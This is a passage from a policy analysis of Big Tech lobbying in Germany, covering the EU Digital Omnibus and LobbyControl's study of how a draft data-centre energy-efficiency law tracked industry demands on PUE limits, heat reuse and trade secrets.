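The data part of the Omnibus is still a proposal. The Council has to negotiate it with the Parliament, where members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy by October 2026, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The limit on access requests remains contested. In November, the news site netzpolitik.org reported in its running coverage, *Digitaler Omnibus*, on a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

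The Bundestag adopted Germany's law implementing the AI Act in June 2026. The law mainly settles who enforces the Act in Germany, and it gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks. National law can't remove duties that the Act imposes, so companies that want looser rules have to get them in Brussels. In Berlin they can still try to influence how strictly the authorities supervise them and how Germany votes in the Council.

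### Did Germany have its own reasons?

The government can make a good case that it would have taken much the same position without Big Tech. Its *German Proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025) refers to the coalition agreement, which the parties concluded before Altman first met Wildberger. They had agreed to discuss exempting small and medium-sized companies, non-commercial activities and low-risk data processing from the GDPR. The government gives the example of a tradesperson's customer list, which has little to do with OpenAI's business. Even Schrems, a fierce critic of the proposals, told noyb that Germany has traditionally opposed the GDPR. He suspects that politicians find it easier to blame an EU law than to fix Germany's problems with digitisation.

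German industry also wanted changes to the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. Siemens and SAP called for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI rules. Bitkom asked for later deadlines for high-risk systems and less overlap with existing product law. Bitkom belongs to DigitalEurope, so some demands that the January study attributes to Big Tech are also demands of German industry. Von Eynern and Schnock also cite weak growth and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness as reasons for the EU's change of course, but they think years of tech lobbying made politicians more receptive.

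The tech industry's published replies add little to this. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and five associations to respond to the January study (*EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*). DigitalEurope (2026) replied in February, welcoming the chance "to clarify its positions".

The coalition agreement doesn't cover everything Germany later supported, which weakens the government's case. An exemption for small firms would not help OpenAI, whereas easier AI training on personal data helps the companies with the most data and the largest models. The coalition's programme explains why Germany wanted to reopen the GDPR, but not why it backed a Council text that included the change on AI training. Lobbying could explain that, but so could Wildberger's own convictions or the hopes of German AI developers.

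Earlier drafts of the German paper would help settle this. If the interior ministry wrote the passage on abusive requests before 16 August 2025, Google's paper can't have caused it. If the passage appeared only afterwards, with a note referring to an industry paper, LobbyControl would have a much stronger case. The government also says it consulted "relevant stakeholders", and a list of the participants and their requests would show whether anyone argued the other side.

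The Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) contains a German submission dated 30 January, and the Council's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) contains another from March. Both submissions date from the Cypriot presidency, when Meta was worried about the direction of the talks. Researchers could also compare them with the lobby papers that companies uploaded for the same months, and count the demands that Germany ignored as well as those it took up.

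The most useful cases for testing LobbyControl's account against the government's own explanation are those in which German companies and Big Tech want different things. According to Watching America's *Big Tech Wants a Say in EU Law* (2025), the heads of Zalando, Personio and Ecosia, among others, wrote an angry letter to Merz in summer 2025 because the government seemed open to giving Big Tech a say in EU rules. The proposed data protection duty for manufacturers is a similar case. If Germany quietly dropped it in the Council while defending easier AI training, that would fit LobbyControl's account, but the government's explanation would be considerably more plausible if Germany kept pressing for the duty against the industry's objections.

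## Tech lobbying and the energy law for data centres

Germany's economics ministry, led by Katherina Reiche, wants to loosen the efficiency rules that data centres have faced since 2023. LobbyControl and two partners compared a leaked draft of the ministry's bill with earlier lobby papers and found that it matched company demands on most points. One passage was almost identical, but its wording comes from an EU directive. Two of the more revealing matches were gone by the time the cabinet adopted the bill in June 2026, though the industry still got a good part of what it wanted.

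### What the 2023 Act requires

The Energy Efficiency Act came into force in November 2023 and set Germany's first statutory efficiency standards for data centres. It covers sites with a capacity of at least 300 kilowatts, which leaves out most small server rooms.

The law's main measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a data centre uses in a year divided by the energy its computers use. If the computers use 10 gigawatt-hours and the whole site, including cooling and lighting, uses 12, the PUE is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. A PUE closer to 1 means that a smaller share of the energy goes to non-computing uses. Under a limit of 1.3, the same site could use 13 gigawatt-hours, which would raise its total consumption by about 8% and its non-computing consumption by half, from 2 to 3 gigawatt-hours.

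PUE usually gets worse when a data centre is partly empty, because the energy used for cooling doesn't fall in proportion to the energy used for computing. If the computers at this site used only 4 gigawatt-hours and the overhead fell from 2 to 1.2 gigawatt-hours, the PUE would be 5.2 ÷ 4 = 1.3 with the same equipment.

Under the Act, data centres that open from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2. Older ones must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. New centres must also reuse at least 10% of their energy, typically by feeding waste heat into a district heating network, and the share rises to 20% for those that open from July 2028. Operators must publish data on each site, such as its electricity use and PUE, and tell customers how much energy the customers' own equipment uses. Companies in general must avoid waste heat and reuse what remains, as far as is possible and reasonable.

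A report for the economics ministry estimated that the Act would cut data centres' electricity use in 2030 by about 2.5 terawatt-hours, which is roughly an eighth of what they use today.

### How the researchers matched the texts

LobbyControl, Campact and the Umweltinstitut München published their comparison in February 2026 and updated it in March. *Wirtschaftsministerium sägt am Energieeffizienz-Gesetz* (Deckwirth, Kraß and colleagues, 2026) is based on a ministry draft dated 1 December 2025, which was not yet public. The trade publisher Table.Briefings has since put the leaked text online, so anyone can check the quotations against the draft itself (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, 2025).

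The researchers searched the lobby register for uploaded papers and for descriptions of what companies wanted from the revision. They also used other lobby papers, including some that companies had written for the digital ministry's data centre strategy. They compared seven changes in the draft with the matching demands and concluded that the ministry had largely adopted the position of big operators such as Microsoft and Google.

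The researchers acknowledge that their material covers only part of the lobbying and is weighted towards publicly accessible papers. They also found no clear Big Tech demand behind one of the seven changes, which would have made it voluntary for companies to report their waste heat to a public platform.

### Three provisions

The Act limits the PUE, a measure of energy efficiency, to 1.2 for new centres. Google asked for "realistic" values without naming a number, and Bitkom called the existing ones very ambitious. The draft raised the limit to 1.3. It also let operators comply by showing that they had designed the centre to reach 1.3 with its computers at least 80% in use, even if it missed that value in practice. The German Datacenter Association, which represents operators, had suggested such a "design PUE" in October 2024, also at 80%. But it had proposed a stricter value, 1.2, and described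 the design figure as an additional measure, whereas the ministry made it an alternative.

Microsoft argued in March 2025 that connecting a data centre to a heating project more than five kilometres away made no sense, because too much waste heat is lost on the way. It wanted an exemption for operators whose cost-benefit analysis shows that reusing the heat is not technically or economically possible. The draft law exempted new centres with no reasonable connection to a heating network within five kilometres, and accepted a cost-benefit analysis as proof.

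The Act requires operators to publish data on each site and has no explicit exception for trade secrets. In March 2025, Microsoft proposed an exception for information protected by EU and national law on trade secrets and confidentiality. The draft contained this exception in almost identical words. It also barred the government from releasing the data it receives unless the data is aggregated and anonymous or the operator agrees.

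The secrecy rule matters because the public knows little about German data centres. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher 2026) reports that the government published its first register of them in August 2026, listing 319 sites by name and 166 anonymously. Burtscher, who worked on the study, compares this with an estimated 2,000 centres that should report. But that estimate covers sites above 100 kilowatts, and the Act applies only from 300 kilowatts, so the real gap must be smaller.

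### From the April draft to the Bundestag

The ministry opened the formal consultation on 9 April 2026, according to the German energy agency dena (2026). Two of the responses, from the internet industry association eco and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, are dated eight days later. Even Bitkom complained that it had too little time to work out a proposal on one point.

In its response, *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), Bitkom welcomed the cost-benefit analysis and the protection of trade secrets. It also supported taking account of how fully a new centre is used, but wanted the EU, not Germany, to set a figure such as 80%. It asked for further changes, including allowances for older centres that are partly empty and for those that need a lot of spare capacity to avoid outages. It warned that strict PUE limits push operators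 towards evaporative cooling, which saves electricity but uses a lot of water. eco (2026) said the draft only partly aligned German law with EU law and called for full alignment. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that the changes would increase energy use and leave Germany even further from its energy savings and climate targets.

The cabinet adopted its version, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), on 24 June. The table compares it with the Act and the leaked draft.

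| Rule | 2023 Act | Leaked draft, December 2025 | Cabinet bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE of new centres | 1.2 | 1.3, in operation or by design at 80% use | 1.2, within four years of opening |
| PUE of older centres | 1.5 from 2027, 1.3 from 2030 | 1.6, then 1.4 | 1.6, then 1.4 |
| Energy reuse in new centres | 10%, rising to 20% | Exemption if no reasonable connection within 5 km | Exemption if no reasonable connection at any distance |
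| General duty to avoid and reuse waste heat | Yes | Replaced by a cost-benefit analysis for large projects | Replaced by a cost-benefit analysis for large projects |
| Data on each site | Operators publish it | Exception for trade secrets | Exception for trade secrets, but researchers may get the data |
| Energy information for customers | Compulsory | Deleted | Deleted |
| Reporting of waste heat | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for data centres above 1 megawatt |

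The industry thus kept its gains on older centres, waste heat, secrecy and customer information. Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reported that the government also gave operators until 2030 to cover all their electricity from renewable sources, which, like the four-year rule, gives them more time than before. But the industry lost the higher limit for new centres and the design PUE. Bitkom also failed to get rid of the separate German reporting platform, which it considers redundant because the EU has one.

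On the day of the cabinet decision, Bitkom (2026) complained that talks between the ministries had made the efficiency rules worse and no longer workable. *Data centre update*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, also says the bill brings only some of the expected relief, mainly because it still measures PUE as an annual average in real operation. These complaints suggest that the lobby did not simply dictate the bill. They don't contradict the study, which was about the December draft.

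The Bundesrat (2026) welcomed the data centre requirements on 10 July. Hausding (2026) reported in *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* that the Bundestag had scheduled its first reading for 24 September. Bitkom (2026) called for further changes on 25 September. Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and the industry had disagreed again before the committee hearing in October. In late October, Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November.

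### Copying or a common source

Comparing the texts can show that a company made a demand before the ministry wrote its draft and how closely the two agree, but not that an official read the company's paper, because both texts may draw on the same source.

This is most obvious for trade secrets, the closest match in the study. Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has the same exception in almost the same words. Microsoft and the ministry could each have copied it from there, so the match is weak evidence of influence. The cost-benefit analysis is also in the directive. The economics ministry says it is revising the Act because the Act goes beyond EU law and should in principle return to the minimum, as the coalition agreement had promised.

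EU law only partly explains the ministry's changes. Bitkom itself says that only the reporting duties and the cost-benefit analysis come from the directive. The PUE limits and reuse quotas are German rules, so a strict return to EU law would have meant deleting them. Instead, the ministry raised the PUE limits by 0.1, a figure found in neither the directive nor the lobby papers the study quotes. This looks like the ministry's own compromise. EU law does require a cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't require Germany to abolish the broader duty to reuse heat.

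Going back to the minimum was also a political choice. In *Umsetzungsstand der Europäischen Energieeffizienzrichtlinie in der Energieeffizienzgesetz-Novelle* (2026), its answer to a question from the Greens, the German government acknowledges that member states can decide how to achieve the energy savings the directive requires. If they use regulation, the savings generally count only where the rules go beyond binding EU law.

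The 80% and five-kilometre rules are better evidence for LobbyControl's case because they are specific and don't come from the directive. Someone in the ministry may well have taken them from industry papers. But 80% could also be a common planning figure among engineers, and the five-kilometre rule could reflect the heat lost over distance. Reiche also held similar views before she took office. In April 2025, while still at the energy company Westenergie, she wrote that a rigid duty to reuse waste heat misses its aim and that operators should have to supply heat where there is demand. The draft may therefore reflect her own convictions, though she formed them in an industry that does business with data centres.

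The researchers' choice of examples also makes the draft look closer to the industry's position than it was. They started from the ministry's changes and looked for demands that matched. They were likely to find some because so many companies and associations were asking for looser rules. They did not count the demands the ministry rejected, such as Amazon's request to delete all the heat reuse requirements, or make a similar comparison with papers from environmental groups. A fairer test would list all the main demands and note whether the draft met each one.

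The study's strongest evidence concerns the coalition agreement. On 24 March 2025, the negotiators' working group on climate and energy agreed to encourage large electricity users "such as data centres" to settle where they help the grid. Three days later, Google emailed negotiators and asked them to delete the sentence, or at least the reference to data centres. The final agreement kept the sentence but dropped the reference. In the same email, Google asked them to adopt a disputed proposal to cut the Energy Efficiency Act back to what EU law requires, and they did.

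Here the researchers have texts from before and after the demand, so they can show that the wording changed in the direction Google wanted. This doesn't prove that Google caused the change, because others wanted the same thing. Bitkom had called for a one-to-one implementation of EU law in November 2024, and the Free Democrats had made a similar argument while the Act was being negotiated. But the government can't treat the coalition agreement as an explanation unrelated to lobbying.

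### US companies and smaller operators

LobbyControl's study does not support its claim that the revision favours US companies at the expense of smaller ones, and its own PUE figures suggest the opposite. Google advertises a global average of 1.09 and Microsoft 1.125, so on average both already do better than the old limit of 1.2. Operators with older or half-empty buildings gain more from a looser limit. About a third of the individually reported centres in the new register have a PUE above 1.5.

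European companies wanted looser rules as well. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and the cloud provider Stackit, asked for changes to the PUE limits, the heat rules and the reporting duties. It lobbied mostly after the ministry had written the December draft, so it probably didn't shape that text, but its demands show that a German competitor of Amazon and Microsoft expected to benefit from looser rules. The French cloud company OVH wanted closer alignment with EU law. SAP had asked the previous government to suspend the duty to inform customers, and the ministry then deleted that duty entirely.

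The cabinet bill would exempt some smaller data centres from the standards. It covers only those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, in line with the EU definition, while the Act's threshold is a 300-kilowatt electrical connection for the site. Outside the data centre rules, the bill raises the energy use at which companies need an energy management system from 7.5 to 23.6 gigawatt-hours a year, as the German car makers' association had requested.

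LobbyControl's argument about secrecy is stronger. Deckwirth and colleagues write that large US operators, including Google, already cite trade secrets when they refuse to disclose their electricity and water use. An efficient smaller provider could use published figures to win customers, but not if its rivals' data stayed confidential. The heat exemption may also benefit companies that build large new sites far from any heating network the most. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how much each operator saves under each change, but the bill allows companies to withhold the site data that would help show this.
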